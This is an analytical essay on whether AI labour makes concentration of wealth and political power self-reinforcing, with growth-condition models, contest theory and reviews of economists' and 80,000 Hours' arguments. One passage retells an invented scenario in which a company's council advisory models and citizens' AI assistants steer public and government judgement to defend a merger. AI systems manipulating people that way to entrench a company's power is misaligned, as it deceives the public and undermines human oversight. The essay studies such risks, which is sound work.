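# Wealth, political power and AI labour: whether concentration becomes self-reinforcing

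## How wealth and political power feed each other, and what AI labour changes

In most societies, rich people have more say over public decisions than poor people do, and people who have a say in those decisions have more chances to become rich. Economists and political scientists therefore study wealth and political power together. Wealth is everything a person, family or company owns, such as land, houses, shares, factories, data centres and cash, minus what they owe. Political power is the ability to decide, or at least influence, what a government does and which rules everyone else must live under.

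Some political power is formal, meaning that the law grants it, such as a citizen's vote or a minister's right to sign an order. The rest is de facto power, which comes from what someone can do or withhold. Generals have it because soldiers obey them, lenders because the government depends on their loans, and train drivers because they can stop a capital city's trains by striking. Formal power can be almost perfectly equal, with one vote for each adult, while de facto power is far from equal.

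### The two links

Suppose a developer owns land at the edge of a town, and the law allows only farming on it. The developer pays for much of a council candidate's campaign and hires a planning lawyer to write the case for new houses. The candidate wins and takes the developer's calls. This is the first link, from wealth to political influence. The council then votes to allow the houses, which makes the land worth ten times as much. This is the second link, from political influence back to wealth. All of this can be legal, and the developer now has more to spend at the next election.

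At the scale of a country, wealth brings political influence through lobbying, newspaper ownership and much larger campaign gifts. A US donor can give to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Political influence in turn brings wealth through taxes, rules, public contracts and protection from rivals. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes both parts of this loop. It says that growing concentration of wealth makes it easier for the richest to gain political influence, and that controlling a government or a leading company makes it easier to amass wealth.

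The loop between wealth and political power does not always increase concentration. Equalising forces shrink a lead in wealth over time: wages rise, new competitors arrive, heirs divide estates, governments tax, and people sometimes revolt. A lead is self-reinforcing when it grows through its own effects, which happens only if the two links, from wealth to power and from power to wealth, together outweigh the equalising forces. Power today is unequal but still has many holders. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but more than two billion live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

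### Labour between money and results

The developer's money paid for people to write the planning case and knock on doors. Anyone who wants to use money to change a law, beat a rival or persuade a town has to pay for work, and until recently that meant hiring people. Large aims need a great many of them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to keep running. As 80,000 Hours points out, whoever leads such an undertaking has to convince all those people that it is good, or at least acceptable.

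The need to hire people limits what a rich person can do, without any constitution having to provide for it. Few lawyers know a planning code well, and the developer's rivals want the same ones. A buyer who does not know planning law cannot easily tell an excellent lawyer from one who merely sounds competent, and so pays for reputation or hires badly. Some people will not take the job at any price, perhaps because they grew up beside the field. Difficulties like these lead some writers to argue that talent is hard to buy. The people who do take the job keep their own opinions. A clerk can send an embarrassing memo to the local paper, and campaign staff can walk out a fortnight before the vote or strike for better pay when the developer most needs them.

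Labour also matters on the other side of the contest, because people without money can supply their own. A retired teacher who opposes the houses has as many hours in the week as the developer, and can spend forty of them canvassing without asking anyone for funds. A hundred such neighbours have far more time than the developer. Voters and volunteers therefore hold a resource that is spread much more evenly than wealth, which can differ between two people by a factor of a million. Rich opponents have had to pay wages to match it.

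### What a buyer of AI labour gets

AI labour is work that AI systems do in place of hired people, paid for by the task or by computing time. The buyer signs no employment contract and has no further obligations once the job is finished. A firm that finds a model good at drafting planning applications can run a thousand copies of it the same afternoon, if it can pay for the computing, without having to search for more workers. Testing one copy also gives the buyer a fair idea of what the others will do.

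An AI model that replaces employees also has no career to protect and no wish to resign. It may still refuse some requests because its developer trained it to, and the developer can close a customer's account. But the power to refuse, which a thousand employees could each have used for their own reasons, now belongs largely to the few companies that train the models and sell access to them.

The freelance market provides early evidence of how buyers behave once they have this option. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 freelancers on the platform Upwork through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. In the job categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT came out. Freelancers' signals of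 skill, such as education, job history and ratings, together lost about 7.8% of their power to predict who got the job, while the hourly rate became a better predictor.

The shift is modest, but it is in the direction one would expect if clients had begun to treat ordinary skill as something they can get anywhere. Part of it could also be because clients learn less from a polished profile once every freelancer can have a chatbot polish one. That would not obviously reduce the weight clients give to past ratings, but the 7.8% figure combines all the signals, so it is impossible to tell from that figure alone how much each explanation contributes.

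### What AI labour can do in late 2026

The most widely used yardstick is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and co-authors (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It does not measure how long the model takes or how long it can keep working. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

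The length of tasks that AI models can finish has since grown faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks to METR's set in an update of 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models can finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Because the tasks changed, these results are only roughly comparable with the March 2025 figure of 50 minutes.

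The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their absolute length. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, as Faisal notes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, enough to turn a working week into about two days or more than two weeks. Multiplying a horizon by the same factor also doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30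 minutes to 5 hours.

The phrase "checkable answers" matters more for political work. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is simple when a computer can test the result and hard when success is vague or slow to appear. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at test design too, with the newest models reaching "borderline above the bar" a year after METR rated models "clearly below the bar".

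Results from inside companies are similarly uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its coding agents, programs that write and run code over many steps. The agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of the complex jobs on inference code, the software that runs a finished model. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard for an employee.

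Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that METR's chart is badly misleading. According to Naam's figures, as reported by Faisal, the length of real work task that models can complete 80% of the time is about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates from METR's chart for the same models, at the same success rate, are 33 and 41 times as long. The 16- and nine-minute figures are not directly comparable with a 50% horizon, because requiring 80% success shortens the horizon.

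Both kinds of result can be right. Much of a planning application can be checked, because it has a set form, a code to satisfy and precedents to cite. A judgement about which councillor might change sides, and what would bring that about, cannot be checked in this way. An election gives only one result, which comes late and has many possible causes. A time horizon of a working week therefore probably overstates what AI can do in much political work.

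### What it costs, and what still needs people

Prices are easiest to see for small jobs. In early 2026 Upwork's managers told investors that AI was cutting into contracts of $500 or less, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about the decline of freelance earnings. Clients used to pay a freelancer tens or hundreds of dollars for jobs of this size, such as translating an ordinary document or designing an event poster, and many now do this work themselves with ChatGPT or a similar tool. AI labour for a poster can therefore cost at most a few hundred dollars, since above that the client would go back to the freelancer.

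Heavy use of AI costs far more. Udinmwen puts the cost of one researcher's coding agents at up to $23,000 in a single day. Anyone spending that much for 250 working days would spend close to $6 million. The developer and the retired teacher can both afford a poster, but only the developer could consider running agents on that scale.

People remain necessary in several roles. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It says people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Freelance work is divided in a similar way. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, but Huxiu also describes experienced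 people who are responsible for a whole result and are doing better than before. Among them are senior marketing consultants who doubled their number of clients with AI's help and raised their rates by 20%. Formal power also stays with people by law, so a buyer of AI labour can use it to produce a speech or a strategy, but not to gain an extra vote or put a model on a council.

### Three questions that people often run together

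One question is whether wealth becomes more unequal. AI could make it so through markets alone, by raising the capital share, which is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers. Greater inequality need not change who governs. For example, if the law caps campaign gifts at $100 and officials enforce the cap, a developer whose fortune doubles can still give only $100.

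Whether wealth buys more power is a separate question, which depends on what a given sum achieves in politics and on decisiveness, which is how strongly a lead in resources turns into a lead in results when two sides compete. Cheap AI labour could let a rich donor do more with the same fortune. It could also give the hundred neighbours competent help with planning law for the first time, and so reduce the developer's advantage over them.

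The claim that wealth and power drive each other is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires showing both that wealth brings power and that power brings wealth. Inequality could grow and money could gain political influence, yet the two might still not reinforce each other. Honest courts and open tenders might prevent people from profiting from their influence, for example, or competition might erode their gains. Writers on AI and power often treat evidence about one of these claims as evidence about all three. A chart of billionaires' fortunes is evidence about inequality, and a successful lobbying campaign is evidence about what money can buy, but neither shows that wealth and power drive each other.

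In every period for which we have evidence, the loop between wealth and political power has depended on people, who were scarce, choosy and able to refuse. When money can buy AI labour instead, does the loop speed up, stall or reverse, and under what conditions?

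## When such a loop grows and when it dies out

The loop between wealth and political power grows when its two links are strong enough to outweigh the equalising forces, and dies out when they are not.

### The growth condition

Compare the wealth of one group, say the richest 1% of a country, with everyone else's. Let x be the group's lead, meaning how far its relative wealth stands above its usual level. The usual level may itself be very unequal, and x is whatever comes on top of it. Measuring x in logarithms makes equal percentage changes count as equal steps. Now suppose that:

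- a 1% rise in relative wealth raises the group's relative influence by a%;
- a 1% rise in relative influence raises its relative wealth by b% in each period, such as a year or an electoral term;
- equalising forces remove a fraction d of the lead in each period.

A wealth lead of x gives an influence lead of ax. That adds abx to the wealth lead by the next period, while the equalising forces take dx away, so the next lead is (1 − d + ab) times the old one. The lead grows if ab is larger than d and dies out if ab is smaller.

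Because a and b multiply each other, a very low value of either is enough to stop the loop. If honest courts and open tenders kept b at zero, the developer's lead would shrink even if it could influence every councillor. Close to the threshold, small differences in the multiplier add up. Over 20 periods, a multiplier of 0.98 cuts a lead by a third, while a multiplier of 1.02 raises it by about half. The multiplier applies to setbacks too. If a crash pushes the rich below their usual level of wealth, they lose influence, and with a multiplier above 1, that loss costs them more wealth than the usual forces restore.

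Investment returns, as well as politics, can change d. Whether and when large pools of capital earn better returns than small ones is an old open question in finance. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that AI will probably settle it in favour of the large pools, and that investors might then pool as much capital as possible and hand the decisions to a few people or AI agents. Better returns for bigger fortunes would offset part of d and could even make it negative, in which case a lead would grow without any help from government. The paper bases this argument on incentives and does not measure returns.

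### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. The rich hold 60 units of money and 1 unit of their own labour, while everyone else holds 40 units of money and 200 of labour. Both sides put everything they have into political work, such as canvassing, drafting and persuading. Each unit of money buys k units of this work, where k is 1 when money hires people, and AI labour raises k. For now, influence is assumed to be proportional to political work, with b at 0.4 and d at 0.3.

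| Work bought per unit of money (k) | Work by the rich | Work by everyone else | Ratio | a | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61 | 240 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 601 | 600 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 6,001 | 4,200 | 1.43 | 0.97 | 1.09 |
| Without limit | – | – | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

When a little money moves from everyone else to the rich and the total stays at 100, a is the percentage change in the ratio of political work divided by the percentage change in the ratio of money. At k = 1, moving one unit raises the ratio of money by about 4.3% and the ratio of work by about 2.1%, so a is roughly a half. At k = 10, a is 0.80. The multiplier passes 1 when k is about 7, and a loop that used to fade then begins to grow, although no law has changed and nobody has made a fortune.

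If both sides had only money, cheaper AI labour would not change the ratio between them, which would be 60k to 40k, or 1.5, at every value of k. The ratio shifts because ordinary people also supply 200 units of labour themselves. When k goes from 1 to 10, the rich side's political work grows almost tenfold, while everyone else's grows only two and a half times, because most of theirs was their own time, which cheaper AI does not increase. People hold time fairly evenly, and it makes up a smaller share of all political work as AI labour is added.

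That result assumes that AI increases how much work money can buy but not how much an hour of volunteering achieves. Suppose instead that free or cheap tools also make each hour of people's own work ten times as productive. The ratio at k = 10 is then 610 to 2,400, the same as at the start, and a is back at 0.49. The retired teacher with a competent assistant on planning law is in this position. So in this example, cheap AI labour favours the rich only if AI adds more to bought work than to people's own work.

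The shift also levels off. However cheap AI labour becomes, the ratio of work can't pass the 1.5 that money alone would give, and a can't pass 1. The lead also stops growing eventually, because as money moves to the rich, the 200 units of labour make up a growing share of what everyone else has left, and each further unit of money adds less influence. With b and d unchanged, the lead stops growing when the rich hold about 72 of the 100 units of money at k = 10, and about 99 at k = 100.

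For a to go above 1, the quality of people's AI, and not just the amount, would have to rise with their wealth. A fixed gap in quality would raise the influence of the rich once and leave a where it was. If being 1% richer also meant having AI that was 0.2% better, a would tend to 1.2. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models something similar in an economic setting. The total supply of labour is fixed, AI takes over all of it, and households receive AI labour according to their relative wealth. One parameter sets how strongly wealth affects each household's share. At zero, everyone gets the same amount. At high values, small differences in wealth among the richest households lead to large differences in AI labour, while similar gaps between poorer households hardly matter. Because the supply is fixed, any household's gain is a loss for others, which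 makes the contest harsher than in the example above. However, the paper assumes that wealth brings an advantage in securing AI and does not test whether it does.

### Decisiveness, and why the poorer side can catch up

The example let influence follow political work one for one. Real contests may be kinder or harsher to the side that does less. Economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. In a common version, side 1's share is

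p₁ = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ),

where F₁ and F₂ are the two efforts and m is decisiveness. If one side does twice as much as the other, it wins twice as large a share at m = 1, eight times as large at m = 3, and only 1.4 times as large at m = 0.5.

In the growth condition, m multiplies a. In the worked example, a never exceeds 0.5 when m = 0.5, so the loop fades however cheap AI labour gets. When m = 2, a is 0.99 even if money can only hire people, so the loop grows without AI. A change in how decisive political contests are could therefore matter as much as the price of the labour used in them.

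The formula is central to a model by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), he argues that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the fight. He offers this as an explanation for why politics so often moves income from rich to poor. In the model, the richer side gains ground only if decisiveness is high enough.

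Heley (2022) restates the model, also under the title *The Paradox of Power*. Each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Their output goes into a common pool, which the contest formula divides between them. Each side chooses the fighting effort that maximizes its own income, given what the other does.

Some invented numbers show how the paradox arises. If one side has resources of 60 and the other 40, their output simply adds up, and m is 1, each side puts 25 into fighting and they split the pool equally. They choose the same amount because moving a unit out of production shrinks the shared pool equally, whichever side moves it. But 25 is well over half of the poorer side's resources. If resources are instead 80 and 20, the poorer side puts all 20 into fighting and the richer side about 25, so the richer side gets 55% of the income despite having 80% of the resources.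 At m = 4 it would get about 85%. Its share of income starts to exceed its share of resources when decisiveness (m) is a little above 3, which is a very one-sided kind of contest.

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model on 279 people in 24 laboratory experiments. The participants mostly behaved as self-interested players in the model would, but they cooperated somewhat more, particularly when they played the same partners repeatedly. This is decent evidence that people respond to the incentives Hirshleifer describes, but not evidence of how decisive elections or lobbying are.

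Two of the assumptions overstate the poorer side's chances. First, all income goes into the pool. In a country with secure property, only the part that taxes and rules can move is contested, so a poor group that stops working to campaign gives up wages it would have kept. Second, each side acts as a single decision-maker. A handful of rich donors might manage that, but millions of people with a small stake each can't do it easily. Hirshleifer also takes the starting resources as given, so the model omits the part of the loop that matters most here, in which winners carry their gains into another round.

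### When the weaker side gives up

*The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models a contest for power over time. Many families or groups build up power and pass it on to their successors. Power takes resources to build and decays without upkeep. In each period the groups compete for a prize, such as public funds or a favourable policy, and those with more power have a better chance of winning. Rivals with similar power keep pace with each other, because a little more power makes a difference to their chances. A group that is far behind gains almost nothing from trying, so it lets its power decay. Depending on where a society starts, it ends up equal, ruled by a few oligarchs or ruled by a dictator.

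Equality becomes harder to sustain as the number of rival groups grows. When all N groups are equally strong, what one group gains from a little more power is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two groups, 0.09 for ten and about 0.01 for a hundred. With enough groups, the gain is smaller than what it takes to maintain that power, and equality breaks down. Papazyan concludes that power in large societies falls into a few hands without outside intervention, and that today's trends towards oligarchy will not correct themselves.

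The weaker side fights in Hirshleifer's model but gives up in Papazyan's, largely because the two models use different contest formulas. In Hirshleifer's, the outcome depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. If the weaker side raises its effort from 1 unit to 2 against a rival's 100, its odds double, so the effort is worth making. In Papazyan's, the outcome depends on the difference between the efforts, and narrowing the gap from 99 to 98 barely helps. Which formula is closer to real elections and lobbying is an empirical question, and whether the loop grows or dies out depends heavily on the answer.

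In Papazyan's model, more decisive contests help keep a nearly equal society equal, because only the strongest can win and everyone has a powerful reason to match the others, but they make the leaders of an unequal society pull away faster. Equality can also survive among more rivals when power costs less to acquire. If AI labour lowered the cost of political organisation for every group alike, it would therefore work against concentration among close rivals.

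Papazyan's model is too limited to support the claim that today's trends won't correct themselves. Its players care only about the coming period. If they are very patient, the result reverses, and equality at the highest level of power is the only stable outcome. Papazyan regards that case as uninformative, but political parties and wealthy families do plan ahead, and it isn't clear how patient they would have to be for the result to change. N is the number of competing groups, so a country of 300 million people with two well-organised blocs may behave like a small society. The model also has no productive capital, and winners consume the prize instead of investing it. Concentration comes from discouragement, without any feedback from wealth to power, and adding that feedback would presumably strengthen it.

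### A threshold between advantage and redistribution

Physicists and mathematicians have also studied the question with models in which many people trade at random, and have found that luck alone can concentrate wealth. In the yard-sale model, two people at a time bet a fraction of the poorer person's wealth on a coin toss. Even though the coin is fair and nobody has any political influence, one person eventually ends up with all the wealth. This happens because each stake is a smaller part of the richer person's fortune, so the richer person can survive a longer run of losses.

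Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, added a wealth tax and an advantage for the richer person to this model. The government taxes wealth at rate τ (tau) and shares out the revenue equally. The richer person has a better than even chance of winning the toss, and this advantage grows in proportion to the difference in wealth, with its strength set by ζ (zeta). If ζ is below τ, no single holder keeps a lasting share of total wealth. If ζ is above τ, the richest holder has a fraction 1 − τ/ζ of all wealth in the long run, which is 9% when ζ is 10% larger than τ and half when ζ is twice as large.

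The condition looks much like ab > d, with the advantage of wealth on one side and equalisation on the other. When the advantage depends on the size of the wealth gap, the oligarch's share climbs from zero once the threshold is crossed, and the rest of the population still holds some wealth. Earlier researchers gave the richer trader a fixed advantage, however small the gap, and found that the model jumped straight to one person owning everything. For AI labour, how the advantage varies with wealth may therefore matter as much as its average size. In this kind of model, a benefit that anyone slightly richer than a rival can buy is worse than one that only comes with a very large gap.

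Boghosian and his co-authors also found that the advantage of wealth has little effect on inequality where redistribution is high, and a large effect where it is low. They suggest that most countries today are probably past the threshold, because their Gini coefficients for wealth lie between 0.6 and 0.8. (The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything.) I would not put much weight on this, because they also say that τ is hard to relate to actual data and that the model lacks production, consumption and more realistic redistribution. It also leaves out work, saving and the division of estates among heirs. The advantage of wealth in the model could come from political influence, but it could equally come from cheaper loans or better accountants. The tax rate also stays fixed however rich the oligarch becomes, so influence never affects taxation,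 the only force in the model that limits the concentration of wealth.

### Two outcomes from the same economy

Redistribution is a political choice, and the economist Roland Bénabou models it as one in *Unequal Societies* (2000). He points out that more unequal rich democracies tend to redistribute less, although standard theory held that they should redistribute more because more of their voters are poorer than average. The Scandinavian countries are both the most equal and the most redistributive in Western Europe, and the United States is more unequal than Western Europe and redistributes less.

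Bénabou's explanation begins with policies that make a country better off overall, such as public schooling for children whose parents can't borrow to pay for it. When incomes are similar, nearly everyone gains from such a policy, so it passes easily. As inequality grows, more people pay more than they get back, and support falls. Beyond some point support rises again, because so many people are poor.

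In the simplest version, everyone either keeps their own income or shares the total equally, and sharing raises the total by a factor of e^B. The fraction of people who support sharing is Φ(B/D + D/2). Here D is the standard deviation of the logarithm of income, a measure of inequality, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the number in brackets to a fraction between 0 and 1. If B is 0.1, a gain of about 10%, support is 73% at D = 0.2, 67% at D = 0.45 and 73% again at D = 1. With one vote for each adult and full turnout, sharing would always win. But Bénabou documents that people with more income and education vote, donate and campaign more. If the poorest 40% never voted, sharing would need the support of 70% of the population to win, so it would pass at D = 0.2 but fail at D = 0.45.

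A lack of redistribution in turn keeps inequality going, because poor families can't invest in their children. A country can therefore stay equal and redistributive, or unequal and not redistributive, with the same technology, preferences and political system. In the growth condition, d is then no longer constant but falls as inequality rises, at least over part of the range, so the economy has two stable levels of inequality. A temporary shock to incomes or politics can move a country permanently from one to the other. A burst of AI profits that lasted only ten years could in principle do this, although Bénabou's paper gives no indication of how large it would have to be.

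More than one outcome can be stable only if the overall gain from redistribution exceeds a critical level and the political weight of the rich is neither too large nor too small. Bénabou's later paper, *Inequality, Technology, and the Social Contract*, examines how changes in technology affect which redistributive institutions can last.

But *Unequal Societies* keeps the political weight of the rich fixed, so the rich in its model never use growing wealth to buy more influence. AI labour might change that weight by making political work cheaper. In the example with B at 0.1, suppose the rich gained enough weight to raise the support that sharing needs from 70% to 75%. Sharing would fail in the equal society too, where 73% want it, even before anyone's income had changed.

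## The view that concentration becomes self-reinforcing

Several writers expect AI to strengthen the loop between wealth and power until the equalising forces can no longer offset it. Their arguments variously start from the labour that money can buy, how governments treat AI companies, what a small group could do with a very large AI workforce, and how unequal the United States already is.

### Why money has trouble buying talent

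Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and for most of its history Blue Origin had much more money. SpaceX still came to dominate the satellite launch business, which suggests that money alone is not enough to hire the best engineers and get the best work out of them.

The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, traces this to talent being scarce, hard to judge and sometimes not for sale, the same obstacles the developer met in hiring lawyers. The best people are often the hardest to attract with money, because top mathematicians and company founders tend to care about the work itself. Start-up investors behave as if they know this, paying very high prices to back a few people in the hope that they will beat competitors with far more money.

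AI could remove each of these obstacles. Today investors compete for the same star researcher because a famous breakthrough is one of the few signs of talent they can recognise. If that researcher is an AI system, its developer can copy it for every customer who can pay for the chips, and competition between the copies drives down the price. An AI mathematician would also do the dull work that a gifted human mathematician turns down. Drago and Laine conclude that money would be more effective at buying results than ever before.

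Copying AI systems could relieve a shortage of skilled political workers, but someone would still have to find out which system is good, which is hard in political work. Copying also helps all rich buyers equally, so two billionaires on opposite sides of a tax bill would not gain an advantage over each other. People who can't pay for the computing, or can only afford a worse system, would lose influence relative to both.

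### Why newcomers would lose their way up

People who change a society often begin without money or power and gain both by being exceptionally good at something. Drago and Laine expect most of these routes to close. AI currently helps small companies do more without hiring, but eventually an investment fund could use AI to run hundreds of start-ups without founders. Scientists would lose out early, because AI improves fastest where there is a clear test of success. Thinkers such as Keynes and Hayek had influence partly because original world views were rare, and AI could produce a great many.

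If outsiders can no longer rise, whoever holds capital when AI replaces most labour keeps the advantage. Drago and Laine also doubt that governments will level wealth on purpose, citing historical research that attributes the great reductions in inequality to war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. In their best case, the world resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well from a common resource but people without capital can't change much. In a worse case, AI trillionaires form a permanent aristocracy.

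The argument about talent mainly implies a lower d in the growth condition, where d is the fraction of a lead that equalising forces remove. If d fell to zero and influence brought no extra wealth, the multiplier would be exactly 1, so today's ranking would become permanent but leads wouldn't grow. For a lead to reinforce itself, influence would also have to bring in wealth, and the argument doesn't show that it would.

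Politics is also among the routes that Drago and Laine expect AI to affect least, because most people will probably want human politicians and because politicians make the rules. Cheap AI could even help candidates with little money. Richer campaigns would gain if only they could afford clearly better AI. For a to rise above 1, as in the worked example, that gap in quality would have to keep widening as fortunes grew.

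### AI companies with the state behind them

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) explains how political influence could bring AI companies more wealth. He calls this outcome a tail risk, an extreme possibility rather than his central forecast. It would come about through many short-sighted steps, without a conspiracy.

Governments want economic growth and fear falling behind China, so they exempt AI companies from land-use, energy, copyright and privacy rules that slow them down. Governments then help pay for AI development, protect the models from theft and begin to choose which companies succeed. Private investors might prefer to back many firms with modest, useful products, but a government racing a rival power wants the most capable model possible, so it favours the few companies most likely to build it.

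State backing makes capital cheaper for these companies, and light regulation makes other businesses more profitable under their ownership, so they buy energy suppliers, chipmakers and software firms. They can also take other firms' profits without buying them. An accounting firm might dismiss half its staff and rebuild its work around one AI model. If the supplier then doubles its price, the firm can't quickly return to its old way of working, and switching to a worse model would put it behind its competitors. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Carvalho calls the overall result an "AI black hole" that absorbs a large part of the world economy.

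The companies spend some of their gains on lobbying, patronage and shaping public opinion, but some of their power depends little on spending. As people lose their jobs, income tax revenue falls just when more of them need support. The government comes to depend on taxes from the AI companies and has to bargain with them over what it funds. The companies can also threaten to cut off access to their AI. A newspaper that relied on one company's AI might find its research tools getting worse after a critical article, and be unable to prove the company did it on purpose. Withdrawing AI labour from a foreign country would work like a national strike. The companies then use their influence to increase their profits, which they can again turn into influence.

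The tax bargain could also work against the companies. Taxes reduce their lead, and the government can itself threaten to withdraw the land, electricity and security it provides. Carvalho expects the bargain to leave the companies with significant power, but that depends on which side could better survive without the other.

His account of economic concentration also depends on a moat, an advantage that keeps competitors from catching up. He finished the first version nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model R1. He took the release as a sign that others could match the leading American models much more cheaply. If small organisations could run equally good AI on their own computers, threatening to cut them off would no longer be effective.

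Carvalho still sees ways for concentration to return. The most advanced uses may need enormous computing power, or governments may restrict AI for security reasons. The profits may also go to companies that build products on cheap models, much as the internet enriched Google and Amazon more than the makers of its equipment.

The economist Mordecai Kurz argues in *How Capitalism Became a Threat to Democracy* (2024) that when one firm dominates a technology, potential rivals would rather cooperate with it than compete, so its market power survives new inventions. If that is right, even cheap AI might not attract enough competitors to reduce the leading firms' profits.

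### Small groups with large AI workforces

Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on extreme power concentration, makes the most direct argument that wealth and power could reinforce each other. She said in an 80,000 Hours interview that AI will make it much easier to turn money into labour, which might create a "much stronger feedback loop between wealth and power". This is harder with human workers, she says, because willing people with the right skills are hard to find, more workers take a long time to raise, and organisations become less efficient beyond a certain size. With AI, a billionaire can pay for more copies of a system, at least until chips run short.

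Hadshar accepts that none of this would concentrate power if everyone's abilities grew equally. She expects unequal growth, because rich people will have more computing power and will turn money into AI labour more efficiently, and because some developers' systems will be well ahead of others. In the worked example, cheap AI labour favours the rich only under much the same condition, that abilities grow unequally. But Hadshar's forecast is about AI that can do most or all human work. She said that if AI stayed at its late-2025 level, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range.

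The 80,000 Hours profile describes three processes that could aid one another:

- Economic forces make some people, companies or countries extremely rich.
- Power grabs give a small group control of institutions such as a government or an army.
- Epistemic interference leaves most people less able to understand what is happening and to organise against it.

Money helps a group prepare a power grab, and control of an institution helps it manage what the public learns. A confused public in turn makes it easier to amass wealth and seize power.

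An invented scenario in the profile combines them. In 2029 a US company called Apex AI automates AI research, and its rivals follow within months. The government, worried about China, puts all AI development under a council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a competitor 60% of the computing power used for US AI. The proposal fails after the council's models predict that blocking the merger would cause economic collapse and citizens' AI assistants defend the merger.

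The last step works only if outsiders have no AI good enough to check Apex's models. Wide access to comparable systems would probably prevent it, and a council might also prevent it by buying its advice from several competing companies.

80,000 Hours suggests that, in more ordinary politics, AI could run a separate campaign to win over each member of Congress, offering money and AI help in the next election. It is unsure how well this would work, since people may already be quite good at resisting persuasion.

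Extreme wealth could also make existing institutions irrelevant without anyone influencing them. Workers earn about half of the world's income, roughly $50 trillion a year, and a company with a monopoly on AI that could do their work might make trillions. If that company or its home country kept growing faster than everyone else, it could end up with almost all resources. The profile lists strict conditions for this. The leader would have to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading and not worry that its own factions might later try the same thing.

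### An economy that is already unequal

Some people who worry about the loop do not expect AI to replace nearly all workers. In *Technology, Capital and Skills*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) wrote in June that he had become somewhat less pessimistic about how AI will divide income between workers and owners, or at least more sceptical of some extreme scenarios.

Krugman's larger concern in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026) is the kind of country in which AI arrives. He imagines it arriving in the United States of the 1950s or 1960s, when wealth was much more equal, taxes were strongly progressive and the government enforced competition law. He thinks the damage from AI would very likely have been limited then. Today a handful of billionaires hold enormous wealth and political influence, which he describes as both a cause and an effect of policy.

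In *Democracy in an Age of Powermaxxing*, Krugman describes a "downward spiral of oligarchy" in which low taxes help huge fortunes grow, larger fortunes bring more power, and more power brings even more favourable policy. The 400 richest Americans had a combined $92 billion in 1982 and $6.6 trillion in 2025, without adjusting for inflation. Balkir and colleagues, whom Krugman cites, estimate that the 400 richest pay an average tax rate of 24%, compared with 30% for the whole population and 45% for high earners who live from their work. Billionaires played little direct part in campaign finance in the 2000s but accounted for almost 20% of campaign spending in 2024.

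These figures are consistent with a spiral but don't prove there is one. Krugman attributes the growth in billionaires' campaign spending both to their larger fortunes and to the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which let companies and unions spend without limit on independent political campaigns. Rising share prices would have increased the wealth of the top 400 even if none of them had any political influence.

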